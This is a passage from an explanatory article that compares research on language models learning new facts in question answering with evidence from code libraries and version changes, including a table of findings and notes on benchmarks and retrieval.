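Kaplan and colleagues also found a likely cause. New facts seem to interfere with old ones that resemble them. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning about invented places named with random codes caused almost no errors, even with a million new facts. If the same holds for code, training on a new release could be especially risky, because most of its functions have the same names as the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not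 test this.

### Where code differs

The table compares the main findings on question answering with the evidence from code.

| Finding on question answering | Does it hold for code? |
|---|---|
| Memory is weaker for rare items | Yes, though Chen and colleagues measured only a correlation |
| Irrelevant pages spoil correct answers | Yes, on 4% of tasks for their larger Qwen model, against 10% on PopQA |
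| Search is needed only for obscure subjects | No, because popular libraries change too |
| Using the evidence fails more often than finding it | Not in their test, where missed pages were the largest single cause |
| The newest page is usually the best | Only if the programmer uses the newest release |
| Retrieval beats training on new facts | Usually, but PriCoder is an exception |

The fourth row may reflect the search method more than the subject. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 with a single BM25 search, while GPT-5.4 could search repeatedly and reword its queries.

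A programmer can test code by running it, but a reader usually has no comparable test for a claim about the world. In experiments by Misra and colleagues, one visible test helped models more than documentation did. Someone asking about a recent election can only compare sources, which may have copied from each other. The difference also affects benchmarks. A test for seaborn 0.13.0 stays valid as long as someone can install that release, but researchers have to keep correcting FreshQA's answers.

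Software also has a clearer authority than news, because maintainers decide what their functions do. News sources may disagree, and none of them can settle the matter that way.

The biggest difference is that code has to use the fact, while an answer in *LiveNewsBench* is usually a short phrase that a model can take from an article. The best system got 90% of the *LiveNewsBench* answers right, but a 70-billion-weight Llama solved under half of the ndonnx tasks with the exact specifications in the prompt. The gap is narrower for harder questions, since GPT-5.4 mini missed 29% of Hu and colleagues' questions even when given only the right pages.

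A model that does not know a function can sometimes write its own version, as many models did in the Ruby on Rails tests, and the program still works, but it cannot work out a fact such as who won last week's match.
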